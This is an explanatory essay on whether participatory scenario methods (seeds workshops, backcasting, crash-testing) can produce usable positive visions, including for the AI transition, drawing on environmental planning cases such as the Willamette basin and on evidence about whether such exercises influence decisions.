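# Can participatory scenario methods produce usable positive visions for AI?

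## What is a participatory scenario exercise, and when is a vision usable?

In participatory scenario planning, people who help make a decision or are affected by it build scenarios together. A scenario is a coherent description of how a system could develop, not a prediction of how it will. The system can be anything people have to plan for, such as a river basin, a fishery or a city's water supply. In a typical exercise, residents, officials, scientists and business owners meet for one or more workshops, describe several futures for the place they share, and work out what those futures mean for present decisions. Hamann, Hichert and Sitas stress in *Participatory scenario planning* that the aim is to explore uncertainty, and that the scenarios in a set usually differ from one another on purpose.

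### Scenarios, visions and forecasts

An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it. Dutch water planners use a set called the Delta scenarios to plan flood protection and freshwater supply. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019) describes two of them. "Rest" combines low economic growth with moderate climate change, and "Steam" combines high growth with rapid climate change. In the middle of the Hoekse Waard, an area of reclaimed land in the south-west, little changes under Rest, while a good deal is built under Steam. The Dutch government has almost no influence over the climate or the world economy, so its plans have to allow for both scenarios, whichever one planners prefer.

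A positive vision describes a future that its authors want and think reachable. Vervoort, van Haasbergen and Beaudoin (2025), in *Visioning and societal transformation*, call it "a future we want". An example is a city where every resident can get and afford enough clean water over the long term, without the city draining or polluting its sources. The pathway is the sequence of actions and events that connects the present to the vision. For the city's water, it might be a programme of pipe repairs, then new tariffs, then a legal limit on pumping.

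Terms vary in this literature. Some researchers call a positive vision a "normative scenario". Dammers and colleagues use "policy scenarios" for desired futures and "contextual scenarios" for exploratory ones. The distinction matters more than the labels because organisers often mix the two. Vervoort and colleagues advise them to use separate activities for what people want and what could happen.

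Unlike a scenario, a forecast is an estimate of what is most likely to happen, usually over a short period and based on past data. For example, a 2004 draft conservation plan for the Willamette River in Oregon included, in its *Management Plan* chapter, a projection that 109,400 spring Chinook salmon would pass Willamette Falls that season. Anyone could check the projection by counting the fish. Dammers and colleagues recommend forecasts where uncertainty is low or the period is no more than five to ten years, and scenarios where many factors interact over decades.

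People sometimes confuse scenario work with opinion polls and citizens' assemblies, which also bring the public into decisions. A pollster might ask a thousand residents of a river basin whether they would pay higher water bills to bring back salmon. The result is a percentage, and respondents don't have to work out together what the basin would then look like. Members of a citizens' assembly, who are drawn by lot, hear evidence, deliberate together and vote on recommendations. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, for instance, asked 150 people in 2019 and 2020 how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. An assembly may use scenarios, but its main product is a list of proposals. Scenario organisers tend to choose participants by role instead of by lot. Vervoort and colleagues want people who can do something about the vision, people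 it may affect, and people who bring a wide range of knowledge about the subject.

### From defence planning to local workshops

Scenario planning began as a formal technique in defence strategy after the Second World War, according to *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024), a review from the University of Michigan. Companies took it up for long-range planning. The oil company Shell went furthest in tying it to decisions, and its policy was to test every significant investment proposal against different scenarios. Environmental scientists later adopted scenarios for large assessments, including the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

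Work on desired futures has partly separate roots. *Crafting Sustainability Visions* (Iwaniec, 2013) traces modern visioning to the 1980s and 1990s. In 1982 John Robinson proposed that energy policy use backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In 1987 Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert published their guide to "future workshops", which centred on ordinary participants. Local exercises have since multiplied. The Michigan researchers drew on reviews of 23 place-based cases, 43 cases in Arctic communities and 42 in mountain regions, among others.

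The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to match or exceed people at most work and institutions adjust. Much of the detailed writing about it describes how it could go wrong, which is why people concerned with AI have become interested in participatory scenario methods. Avoiding disaster still leaves a choice among very different futures, and few of the people who would live in them have had a say. These methods seem to offer a tested way to describe a good outcome with more people involved.

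### What makes a vision usable

A vision is usable if it is specific enough to help someone with power choose between options now. Usability does not guarantee policy uptake, which is the visible use of an exercise's results in a plan, law, budget or other official decision. Uptake also depends on politics, money and timing.

Sustainability science, which studies how societies can meet their needs without wearing out the ecosystems they depend on, has a fairly developed account of what makes a vision good. Iwaniec derives ten criteria from a review of visioning methods and studies and sorts them into three groups. The first group covers what people should want. A vision should be visionary, meaning desirable, far-sighted and to some degree surprising, and it should be sustainable, which includes fairness to later generations.

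The second group covers construction:

- systemic: the parts connect, so that a reader can see how the imagined future works;
- coherent: the goals do not defeat each other;
- plausible: some evidence suggests that the thing can be done;
- tangible: the goals are clear and detailed.

A coherent vision deals openly with conflicts between its goals. For example, a city that wants both abundant open space and dense neighbourhoods has to decide which neighbourhoods will get denser and which will stay as they are. Iwaniec bases plausibility on what people have done before, done elsewhere or shown to work in a pilot. One example, taken from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, is a vision for city budgeting that Porto Alegre in Brazil had already put into practice. A tangible goal needs a more specific target than "better than last year", because a river can be cleaner than last year and still be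 filthy.

The last group concerns the vision's power to bring about change. A vision should be relevant (it sets out who does what), nuanced (it has priorities), motivational and shared.

These are criteria for a good sustainability vision in general. To find out whether a vision helps somebody choose, a shorter checklist is enough:

1. The vision ranks real options. Someone facing two courses of action that are both available can tell which comes first and what has to be given up for it.
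2. It has a pathway. Iwaniec treats the pathway as a separate product from the vision, which is reasonable in theory, but a minister with four years in office can do little with an end state alone.
3. It names who must act. "Society" and "stakeholders" do not count.
4. It survives a stress test, a check of whether it still works under several different scenarios, including unfavourable ones.
5. The people it affects endorse it. Unanimity is too much to ask; Iwaniec looks for a critical degree of agreement among the relevant groups.
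6. People can revise it. It includes measures that would show it going wrong, and somebody has the job of checking them.

The fourth test requires much more than plausibility, and Dutch planners ran into trouble without it. Their Randstad 2040 strategy, for the urban belt in the west of the country, considered only two scenarios, both with high economic growth. Dammers and colleagues recount that when the economic crisis hit in 2008, it was unclear which of the planned investments would be worth making in a low-growth economy. They suggest splitting a vision into a core that holds in every scenario and contingent parts that hold in only some. A housing plan might commit now to the number of homes needed even with the lowest population growth, and add suburbs only if monitoring shows the population growing faster. Such a plan passes both the fourth and sixth tests.

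The checklist leaves out motivation, which is better treated as a separate virtue because even an inspiring vision can leave a budget committee with no idea what to fund. Some would call the omission serious. Vervoort and colleagues cite research showing that people who encounter a future truly different from the present have a good chance of being inspired to act. Iwaniec, writing twelve years earlier, judged research on whether inspiration turns into motivation for change to be early and inconclusive.

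There are two more substantial reasons to be cautious about this checklist. First, Iwaniec assembled the ten criteria from the literature, not by comparing visions that worked with visions that failed, and asks for more empirical evidence that they are valid. The six tests are taken from those criteria, so they have the same weakness. Second, some practitioners would say that the checklist measures the wrong thing. Hamann and colleagues consider the collaborative process, rather than the scenarios, to be usually the most important outcome. An exercise can fail all six tests and still produce social learning, a change in what participants understand that comes from working with each other. That learning may well be worth having even if the exercise doesn't produce a usable vision.

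### Two visions of one river basin

The Willamette basin in western Oregon illustrates the checklist because people there wrote a vague vision and a specific one within a few years. In 2001, about 2.3 million people lived in the basin, some 70% of the state's population. Its wild spring Chinook runs had fallen from around 300,000 fish to 3,000.

The vague vision comes from an executive order that Governor John Kitzhaber signed in 1998. *The Willamette Restoration Strategy* (Jerrick, 2001) reprints it. According to the order, the basin "must attain a dynamic balance between diverse human and ecological needs" and should have healthy watersheds, native species, clean drinking water, safe recreation and a vibrant economy.

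Suppose a county commissioner has to decide whether a farm on the floodplain should stay a farm, become housing or return to forest. The order supports all three. It has no dates or sequence of steps, and it makes "residents" responsible for carrying it out by providing leaders with a mandate and resources. Nobody could stress-test it or find grounds to revise it, because it is hard to imagine what would count as failure. It would probably do well on endorsement, since few people object to clean water and a strong economy when they do not yet know what they would have to give up for either.

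The specific vision, Conservation 2050, was one of three futures. According to the PNW Ecosystem Research Consortium's *Trajectories of Change*, representative citizens set plausible assumptions for each about towns, farms, forests and water use, and scientists turned the assumptions into maps of the whole basin. Plan Trend 2050 continued existing policies, Development 2050 loosened them, and Conservation 2050 put more weight on protecting and restoring ecosystems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the main results in 2002 in *Willamette Basin Alternative Futures Analysis*.

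Under Conservation 2050, the basin loses 15% of the prime farmland it had in 1990, mostly to natural vegetation, but most of the ecological measures recover between 20% and 70% of what they had lost since Euro-American settlement. Under Development 2050, the basin loses 24% of that farmland. The maps show where all this would happen. The commissioner can use this information to rank the options, and people who care most about farming or fish can argue from the same figures about whether the ecological recovery is worth the lost farmland.

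Conservation 2050 does less well on the other tests. Its maps show how the landscape changes every ten years, but not the laws or payments to farmers that would bring those changes about, so they provide half a pathway at most. It also offers little help on water. Human water consumption rises by 40% to 60% in all three futures, and according to the EPA summary, cutting withdrawals substantially would probably require major changes to Oregon's water rights laws. The citizens' group did not consider such changes plausible, so the maps don't include that option. Comparing the three futures is not a stress test either, because each assumes that the population grows from 2.0 to 3.9 million by 2050. The comparison shows what different policies would do under one set of conditions, but not how Conservation 2050 would fare with, for example, five million people.

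The restoration strategy itself supplied some of the missing pieces. A 26-member board of farmers, foresters, businesses, tribes, environmental groups and officials presented it to the governor and legislature in 2001. The strategy centred on a map of restoration opportunities that the scientists had made while developing Conservation 2050. The board added 27 actions, each approved by at least 80% of members. It also organised more than 200 measures for state and federal agencies under its own goals, proposed indicators of progress, and asked for an organisation to keep refining the strategy. This went a long way towards naming who must act, winning endorsement and allowing for revision. But the board had no legal authority to require the actions, and it did not rank them. Jerrick writes that they must be pursued "in full and in concert", which does not help a legislature that can fund only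 ten of them.

The 2004 plan has the same mixture in a single document. Its vision statement describes citizens who enjoy "a quilt-work of natural areas, working landscapes, and distinctive communities". The plan does not single out a most important strategy, partly because local people had not yet properly discussed the basin's problems. But a page later, the *Management Plan* lists priorities for the next 10 to 15 years, with getting fish past the dams at the top. It later sets a target of 900 to 1,500 bull trout and names five dams that would need fish passage to reconnect the trout of the upper basin. Only those later pages would be useful to a dam operator. The checklist therefore has to cover everything an exercise produces, including maps, targets and task lists as well as the vision statement.

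## How does a workshop build a positive vision?

The Willamette futures started from assumptions that citizens had chosen. In the seeds method, participants instead begin with small existing projects and imagine them grown large. In participatory backcasting, they begin with a problem and describe a future in which people have solved it. Crash-testing is a different kind of exercise because participants begin with a policy that a ministry has already drafted, so somebody else has set the aims.

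### Growing a future from seeds

A seed is a small existing project or practice from which a workshop imagines a larger future. Bennett, Solan and colleagues (2016) proposed the idea in *Bright spots* because they found most global visions of the future were bleak, utopian with no clear way to get there, or hardly different from the present. They suggested starting from things people already do at the margins of society. To find examples, they sent a form around networks of sustainability researchers and practitioners, asking what problem each initiative tackled, who kept it going and how it might spread. The first 100 entries include the High Line, a park on a disused railway in New York, and the campaign to persuade investors to drop fossil fuels. The researchers kept every entry, so the collection is evidence of what people in those networks found promising but not of what works.

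The first workshop to build visions from these seeds ran for three days in Cape Town in November 2016. *Scenarios of Good Anthropocenes in southern Africa* (Hamann, Biggs and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure and the results. (The Anthropocene is a name for the present age, in which human activity shapes the whole planet.) The organisers chose twelve seeds and divided them into four sets of three. Each set combined one technology of worldwide importance with two mostly southern African initiatives. The organisers made the sets as mixed as they could, to provoke unusual connections. They gave each set to a group of five or six people with a facilitator. The groups included scientists, practitioners, artists and people who ran a seed project or knew it well.

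Each group then went through the same steps:

1. Participants imagined each seed as the normal way of doing things. What if artificial meat were the main source of protein?
2. They traced the consequences on a "Futures Wheel", with the mature seed in the middle, its direct effects in a ring around it and the effects of those effects further out. For artificial meat, the first ring might contain fewer cattle, the next unused grazing land, and the last a dispute over who gets the land.
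3. They filled in a table of how each seed would affect the other two, and drew lines between the three wheels wherever consequences helped or obstructed each other.
4. They presented a first outline as one picture, three invented statistics and a headline or social comment.
5. They added detail with two sets of prompts. One covers social, technical, economic, environmental, political and value changes. The other, called Verge, is about daily life: how people in this world relate to each other, for example, or what they throw away.
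6. They looked for a pathway with a chart called Three Horizons. The first horizon is the present order, the third is the desired future, and the second is the transition, in which old and new ways of doing things clash. Participants marked what had to decline, what had to grow and where the turning points came.
7. They performed their future for the other groups. Nobody had told them how to do this, and all four chose role play.

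Most scenario teams cross two large uncertainties, such as economic growth and climate change in the Dutch Delta scenarios, and write a story for each combination. Hamann and colleagues cite critics who call the results an "imaginative flatland". The seeds method borrows instead from a technique called Mānoa, which is meant to get as far from the present as possible. Judging by the order of the seed list and the content of the stories, the four groups worked with the following sets of seeds.

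| Vision | Seeds | The imagined world |
|---|---|---|
| Rhiz(h)ome | Cryptocurrency; an urban food garden; a network for small-scale city building | Many small, green cities keep shared digital records of ownership. People look after land as stewards. Some larger bodies remain, to share out resources and settle conflicts. |
| Post Exodus | Gene editing; a campaign to make streets shared spaces; a firm that researches poor communities | After wars over food and water, the elite leave for space colonies. Those who stay live very long lives in linked villages and settle disputes through dialogue. |
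| Demos42 Ubuntunse | Artificial intelligence; an urban think tank; a youth network for slow food | A benevolent superintelligence connects everyone. Buildings change shape as needed, food grows in shared gardens, and borders have gone. |
| Radical TransLocal | Artificial meat; community management of natural resources; a social enterprise offering training | Communities debate under trees and vote daily by device, from the age of five. An AI called VERITAS works out the full ecological cost of what each person uses. |

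The four groups developed their stories separately, but in all four, power moves from central government to local communities, inequality falls, and people are closely connected to each other and respect nature. Sharing replaces much of the buying and selling, and people work for fulfilment. The groups disagreed more about technology. In Demos42 it merges almost completely with human experience, while in Rhiz(h)ome it remains a practical tool. They also gave nature different roles. In Post Exodus and Radical TransLocal, reconnecting with nature changes people's idea of what a human being is. In the other two visions, nature is mainly a model for designing cities and communities.

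Some of this similarity comes from the method, which pushes every group to depart from the present but not to differ from the other groups. Hamann and colleagues mention a later workshop in the Canadian Arctic whose organisers added axes of uncertainty to the seeds. The stories varied more but still had a lot in common, which the Arctic researchers attributed to their participants' shared hopes.

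Demos42 is the vision most closely related to advanced AI. Its superintelligence is kind because it grew out of investment in African communication networks and absorbed the spirit of Ubuntu, a philosophy that sees each person as part of a larger whole. The group discussed a malign AI and considered it a major threat to the vision, but the story leaves out the hardest part, which is how anyone made sure the AI would be kind. Hamann and colleagues found the same gap in all four groups, which said little about governing rapid technological change.

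The pathways had other weaknesses. Participants struggled most to imagine how the people who hold power now would lose it. In Post Exodus those people fly away, and in Demos42 a financial collapse and the loss of industrial jobs make way for change. Radical TransLocal takes a more ordinary route through land reform and new property rights, and uses the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a way to introduce its ecological accounting system. The groups also proposed steps that governments could take immediately, including a common passport for southern Africa and investment in community-owned renewable energy. These proposals are usable, but a government could adopt either of them without supporting any of the four visions.

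### The Northern European version

Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues repeated the exercise outside Stockholm in June 2017, with 26 participants and the same facilitator (*Seeds of good anthropocenes*, 2019). Their twelve seeds included Spain's 15-M anti-austerity movement, a project to restore Scotland's Caledonian forest, self-driving cars and the revival of extinct species. They set the stories about 100 years ahead, to leave time for large changes, and put an artist in each group. They added a final step in which participants compared the scenarios by what had grown, what had declined, where the conflicts lay and what conditions had made the transition possible.

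The results resembled those from Cape Town. In the groups' visions, nation states and multinational companies lost power to communities and cooperatives, cities became greener, and people shared more, owned less and spent less time in paid work. One group went much further and imagined people who had modified themselves to communicate by telepathy. All four groups needed a crisis to break up the old order. They found it easy to imagine seeds growing, but hard to imagine corporations, armies and top-down governments shrinking without a dictatorship or a collapse.

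The more useful finding is that the Stockholm stories gave a central place to subjects that standard scenarios tend to leave out: gender roles, inequality, ownership, local government and the place of work in people's lives. Global environmental scenarios usually vary large forces such as technology, trade, population and environmental policy. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues argue that their writers often assume, without saying so, that social relations will stay roughly as they are. Modellers tend to omit these subjects because they are hard to quantify.

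For example, many scientists have asked how much land and farm output it will take to feed ten billion people, assuming that diets will keep changing as they have in the past. The answer could be very different if more countries pass a peak in meat consumption, as some appear to have done. Similarly, people who discuss how to reduce consumption generally assume that it means owning fewer things, and seldom consider sharing more of them.

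Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues present their scenarios as hypotheses for modellers to explore, not as advice to governments. This is reasonable for four stories written in three days. The workshop was a methodological experiment that was not tied to any policy, and they say that an exercise meant to inform decisions would need participants with a wider range of values.

### Working backwards from a goal

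Participatory backcasting, in which a group works back from a desired future to the present, is closer to ordinary planning. Researchers in the Netherlands began involving stakeholders in the technique in the early 1990s (Quist, 2007, *Backcasting for a sustainable future*). Backcasting suits long-term problems that present trends help cause, since a forecast would only extend those trends.

The version taught at TU Delft (2007) has five steps. Participants analyse the problem, describe the future they want, work out what changes it requires, draw up an agenda for action, and then try to get other people to carry it out. In the course's example, about new protein foods that could replace meat, the third step produces three kinds of change: food companies need new knowledge and technology, the livestock sector has to shrink while a new sector grows beside it, and consumers have to accept a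 different place for meat in their diet. Sorting the changes this way stops a group from treating the whole problem as one of engineering.

One of the main differences between backcasting studies is how much prominence organisers give to stakeholder participation, according to *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, a summary by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making* (Pesch and Quist, 2010) explains that organisers invite people to criticise a design from different angles, supply new ideas and help put the results into practice. Even participatory studies do not try to assemble a cross-section of the public. Putting the results into practice requires influential people from politics and industry, who usually depend most on the status quo.

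A backcasting project in Carnisse, a neighbourhood in Rotterdam, shows the steps at a small scale. Carnisse has about 10,500 inhabitants of around 170 nationalities, and in 2011 budget cuts were threatening its main community facilities. In *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena*, Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues describe how researchers there combined backcasting with transition management, a Dutch approach that relies on a small group of energetic "frontrunners" and puts more weight on experiments and follow-up than backcasting does.

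The researchers spent six months doing interviews and going to local meetings before inviting residents, artists, local entrepreneurs and officials who were already active in the neighbourhood. In February 2012 this group discussed the researchers' analysis of the area and chose the most important topics, including government cuts, diversity and housing upkeep. In March and April the participants worked out what they needed from the community centre and wrote a vision for 2030 called "Blossoming Carnisse". In May they split into three small groups and worked backwards from each part of the vision, charting the changes required, specific activities and the key people for each. At the end of the evening they discussed how to use the results and proposed a neighbourhood conference where everyone could help write a common agenda.

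The "Blossoming Carnisse" vision is not much more specific than Governor Kitzhaber's order for the Willamette. Its headings include living with each other, a green oasis and places for everybody. The charts from the May meeting are more useful because they connect those headings to activities and people. The group also had one concrete goal, to save and reopen the community centre, and this became the project's first experiment.

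### Crash-testing a draft policy

Backcasting on its own can run into the same trouble as the Randstad 2040 strategy if conditions change after the group has worked out its route. Crash-testing addresses this problem. *Crash-testing policies* (Veeger, Mason-D'Croz and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to the procedure that draws on nine policy processes in Latin America, all supported by an international research programme on climate change, agriculture and food security.

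The organisers first need a set of exploratory scenarios. For Central America, 28 people from government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations built a set that runs to 2050. They listed the factors that might change the region, ranked them by relevance and uncertainty, and kept the top four: markets, state capacity, water and wealth distribution. They described two to four possible futures for each factor. State capacity, for instance, could be high, fragmented or low. They struck out any of the 96 possible combinations that made no sense, such as a weak state with well-regulated markets, and a mathematical model picked six that were as different from each other as possible. The participants chose four of the six and wrote a story for each.

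In "Mayan prophecy", strong states plan for the long term and inequality is low. In "Mayan collapse", ecosystems have broken down and multinationals ignore environmental rules. Modelling teams added estimates of income, farm output and food supply, which make sense only alongside the stories. Once the models include climate change, "Mayan prophecy" has almost the same amount of food per person as "Libertarians without liberty", a future of weak states and rising inequality. Veeger and colleagues still expect more people to lack food in the more unequal future.

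Once the scenarios are ready, testing a policy takes two or three days and no more than about 25 people. The group should include both experts and people the policy is meant to benefit.

1. Small groups review the draft, each taking the part it knows best, and add what is missing.
2. They adapt the regional scenarios to the country and to the subject of the policy.
3. They take every measure through every scenario. If nobody could carry the measure out under those conditions, they write down why and how to change it.
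4. They compare the comments from all four scenarios. Measures that work in most of them stay as they are, and the group reworks the rest.

Honduras used the procedure in 2014 on its draft strategy for adapting farming and food production to climate change. The workshop in Choluteca, one of the most climate-vulnerable regions, brought together ministry field staff, farmers' organisations, agronomy students and researchers. Officials leading work on the strategy helped run it. The participants adapted the Central American scenarios to issues the strategy depended on, including access to water and training for farmers.

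Suppose the draft had relied on government advisers visiting every farm. That might work in "Mayan prophecy", but in a future with a weak state the government would have nobody to send. The participants might then propose that farmers' organisations do the training, with government support where it exists. A crash-test produces a list of such changes. In Honduras it led to several additions to the strategy, including an information system to help vulnerable communities through extreme weather. Officials took up the recommendations in three of the five cases the guide describes.

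Crash-testing does not produce a positive vision, because participants never have to agree on what they want farming in Honduras to become. The draft plan already contains the aims, and the scenarios describe conditions that the ministry cannot control. "Mayan prophecy" is a pleasant scenario, but participants use it only as another set of conditions to test the plan against. Crash-testing can therefore make a plan more robust without improving its aims. It may also favour caution, because a measure that would do enormous good in one scenario and fail in three looks worse than a modest one that works in all four.

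### Backcasting inside unfavourable futures

*Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a project on the future of Europe's fresh water that used both procedures. About 30 people met at its main workshops, half of them stakeholders and half experts from the project. They first wrote four exploratory scenarios for 2050. In "Economy First", markets and globalisation dominate. In "Fortress Europe", Europe closes its borders because of security concerns. In "Policy Rules", the European Union leads, with mixed success, and in "Sustainability Eventually", local networks slowly take over.

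At the last workshop, the organisers told participants to treat these scenarios as fixed. Four groups had the same goal, sustainable management, supply and use of water, and each had to reach it within one of the scenarios. The groups listed the obstacles and opportunities in their scenario, set milestones, and named actions and the people who would have to take them. Together they produced 243 items. Kok and colleagues compared the four plans and identified 15 elements that could work in all of the scenarios.

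The goal itself changed during the process. In "Fortress Europe" it became sustainable water as far as security allowed, and in "Economy First" as far as economic interests allowed. From such changes, people who hold a vision can learn how much of it would survive if others had different priorities. The measures that recurred were fairly general. All four groups wanted to raise public awareness, for example, but they disagreed about when, by whom and for what purpose. Lack of money was a problem in every plan. The stakeholders who filled in a questionnaire were satisfied overall, but somewhat more critical of the backcasting and the robust strategies than of the exploratory scenarios.

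### Keeping several values in view

Backcasting usually requires a group to agree on one goal. This can hide disagreement, particularly about nature, which people value for different reasons that can't be reduced to one another. To try to address this, experts working with IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, developed the Nature Futures Framework as a common starting point for positive scenarios.

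The framework is a triangle, and each corner stands for one way of valuing nature. At "Nature for Nature", other species and ecosystems matter for their own sake. At "Nature for Society", nature matters for what it provides, such as clean water, food and protection from floods. At "Nature as Culture", it matters as part of people's identity, traditions and relationship with a place. Most people care about all three to some extent, so most visions fall inside the triangle.

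On a floodplain, for example, a group near the first corner might want to restore the river's old channels and keep people out. A group near the second might want to use the same land to store floodwater, with some farming in dry years. A group near the third might want to protect a traditional fishery and local families' right to run it. A workshop that used the framework would develop all three visions, so participants wouldn't have to merge them into a single ideal that nobody fully wants. It would look for measures that appear in all three, such as removing a particular embankment, and record where the visions conflict, for instance over who may enter the land.

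The framework provides no basis for choosing between corners when the measures conflict, and every corner is based on the premise that nature should do well. It therefore leaves out the view of a developer who wants to build houses on the floodplain, even though he will probably take part in the planning hearing.

### What each method contributes to a usable vision

The table compares the three procedures with the six tests of a usable vision.

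| Test | Seeds method | Participatory backcasting | Crash-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks real options | No | Sometimes, if the agenda sets priorities | Partly: it separates measures that work in most scenarios from those that don't |
| Has a pathway | In outline, with little on how existing powers decline | Yes | Only if the draft has one |
| Names who must act | Rarely | Yes, if participants fill in the actors | Only if the draft does |
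| Survives a stress test | No | Only if organisers add scenarios, as Kok and colleagues did | Yes |
| Affected people endorse it | Participants only | Participants only | Partly: some affected groups can change the draft |
| People can revise it | No | Only if organisers add monitoring, as in Carnisse | Once, before adoption |

The seeds method does badly on this checklist, which it was not designed to meet. Its strength is widening the range of futures people consider, and a group that goes straight to backcasting may choose a goal that only slightly improves on the present. A workshop could sensibly use seeds to generate ideas, then backcasting to work out the steps, then a crash-test to check the result. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues similarly propose following a seeds workshop with exploratory scenarios that test its vision and pathways.

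Even that combination would leave two gaps. First, the vision may lack endorsement outside the workshop. Two dozen people can agree on a vision that nobody else has heard of, and the Nature Futures Framework helps only by making it harder to present one group's values as everybody's. Second, participants may not rank their goals, because none of the three procedures requires them to find out what they would have to give up for the future they describe. In the Willamette basin, scientists worked out those trade-offs. If a workshop's vision is supposed to guide a budget, someone needs to do the same, preferably before the participants become attached to it.

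## How often have environmental exercises changed decisions?

Even a vision that passed all six tests would matter little if nobody acted on it. Environmental researchers and planners have run participatory scenario exercises for more than twenty years, but we still can't say how often officials have used the results. In the largest sample anyone has mapped, about 18% of publications report that the scenarios contributed to a management plan. Few people went back to check, so the true share could be much higher, and the share of plans that would have been different without the exercise could be lower.

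### Five levels of effect

An exercise can have an effect at five levels. The table uses an imaginary workshop about a floodplain.

| Level | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learn | A farmer understands why the town downstream floods | She was already interested, which is why she came |
| Relationships form | The farmer and the water manager now phone each other | They would have met at the planning hearing anyway |
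| A plan's text changes | The river plan gains a section on storing floodwater on fields | The official who drafted it had always meant to include one |
| A law or budget changes | The county pays farmers to let their fields flood | An election, a new national grant or a bad flood |
| The environment changes | Floods damage fewer houses | Several dry years in a row |

Effects further down the table are harder to attribute to the exercise. A researcher can survey participants on the morning and evening of a workshop, and little else will have happened to them in between. A budget may take three years to change, and everyone who votes on it has other reasons for their vote. If fewer houses flood, the weather could also be a cause.

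*Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) divides the effects of scenario planning by time. "Outcomes" are changes within about a year, such as what people have learned and whom they work with. "Impacts" are new policies and strategies that people carry out because of those outcomes, usually after more than a year. A policy that matches a workshop's advice is therefore not an impact if the government would have adopted it anyway.

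Exercises produce so much advice that some of it is likely to match later policy by coincidence. Some of the 243 items from Kok and colleagues' European water project would probably have appeared in later water policy even if the participants had never met. Thorn, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of participatory scenario planning to envision mountain social-ecological systems*, say the number of strategies makes it hard to assess the influence of these exercises on decisions.

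Evaluators can also miss a real effect. Goodspeed (2017) points out in *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning* that people may absorb a successful plan so thoroughly that they stop citing it. Anyone who searched later documents for the plan's name would then wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Goodspeed's framework classifies changes by whether they occur in thinking, in institutions or in the wider system, and by whether they affect individuals, organisations or the place as a whole, giving nine categories. These distinctions are useful because a change in one category does not guarantee a change in another. In a Californian project that Goodspeed cites, some participants came to think quite differently, but few lasting changes followed in their organisations. People may also change where they live because mortgages become harder to get, without learning anything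 from planners.

Planning researchers also disagree about what success means. Some check whether events conformed to the plan. Others, following Mastop and Faludi, ask whether the plan played a tangible part in the choices of the people it was written for. For example, a city might plan to build a second reservoir only if its population passes a certain size. If the population stays small and the city builds nothing, the plan would fail a simple conformity check even though it worked as intended. Asking about choices is the better test for a usable vision, but it usually means interviewing the decision-makers instead of checking what was built.

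### What a comparison group and a later follow-up add

Suppose six of ten counties that hold floodplain workshops restrict building near the river within five years, and so do five of ten similar counties without workshops. The workshops probably account for only one of the six restrictions, so a 60% success rate would overstate their effect. With numbers this small, even that one could be chance.

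The comparison works only if the counties are similar. Counties that hold workshops may have more motivated officials, who would have restricted building anyway. Randomly choosing which counties get a workshop would solve this problem, though a county in a hurry to write its river plan might understandably refuse to wait.

Later follow-ups are also needed, because a report written six months after a workshop cannot include a plan that the county adopts in year three. It will also miss later setbacks, such as participants forgetting most of what they learned or the one official who cared changing jobs. But without a comparison group, a longer wait makes it harder to tell whether the workshop caused a change, since each extra year brings more events that could have caused it. The most convincing design would have both a late follow-up and a comparison group.

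Few studies have examined how often environmental scenario exercises change decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 books, papers and reports that evaluate scenario work of all kinds, much of it in business. It concludes that there is "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about the benefits. Many case studies suggest that scenarios help organisations perform better, but few researchers had tested this by comparing organisations that used scenarios with those that did not.

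The European Environment Agency found only one study that measured performance in this way, and it covered British water companies and IT consultancies. The agency reports that scenario use went with higher profits and returns on capital. Goodspeed, more cautiously, reports that among the water companies it went with somewhat better finances but worse customer service, and that neither link was statistically strong. Critics said the researchers had not examined other differences between the firms. A company with money to spare can afford both scenario workshops and good managers, so the workshops may not have caused the higher profits.

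Goodspeed found 17 empirical evaluations of scenario projects in urban planning, environmental work and management. Most surveyed participants before and after a workshop. A few looked for changes in institutions, and only two examined results in the wider system. One was the study of British firms, and the other checked whether new building permits around Sacramento matched the regional plan.

One of the 17 was a proper experiment. The researchers divided business students into four groups. One went through a full scenario process, one through part of a scenario process, one through ordinary strategic planning, and one through none of these. Students in the full scenario group reported the best decisions, and the wording of a choice influenced them less than before. This is fairly good evidence that scenarios can improve individual judgement. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve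 the decisions of a county board, whose members answer to voters and have to agree with each other.

### How many restoration scenarios reached a plan?

The largest count comes from ecological restoration, the work of helping damaged forests, rivers, farmland and other ecosystems recover. *Existing evidence on the use of participatory scenarios in ecological restoration* (Durrant, Howson and colleagues, 2023) narrowed 18,612 database records and other search results to 106 publications, covering work in 43 countries. It is a systematic map, so it records what researchers did and reported but does not estimate how well it worked.

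In 53 of the publications, the scenarios belonged to a wider restoration project. Only 30 of the 106 explain how the scenarios fed back into a project. Among those 30:

- 19 report that the scenarios contributed to a restoration management plan;
- four report that the organisers passed the results to decision-makers;
- three report that decision-makers discussed whether the proposed measures were feasible.

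Nineteen of the 106 publications (17.9%) report that scenarios contributed to a plan. That share is close to a minimum, because it counts as failures the 76 publications that don't explain what happened. If all 76 of those exercises had contributed to a plan, the share would be 95 out of 106, or 90%. Among the 30 publications that do explain what happened, it is 63%.

A paper might not mention any effect for several innocent reasons. Researchers often publish before the authorities have finished their plan. Most of these publications are journal articles with at least one academic author, and journal editors may be more interested in a new mapping technique than in whether the forestry department acted on the results. Some exercises had no plan to contribute to. If all 19 successes came from the 53 wider projects, the success rate among those projects was 36%, twice the headline figure.

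Still, the true share is probably well below 63%. Researchers have more reason to report what happened to their scenarios if they helped to shape a real plan, since that makes their work look more important. The 30 publications that explain what happened are therefore likely to overrepresent successes.

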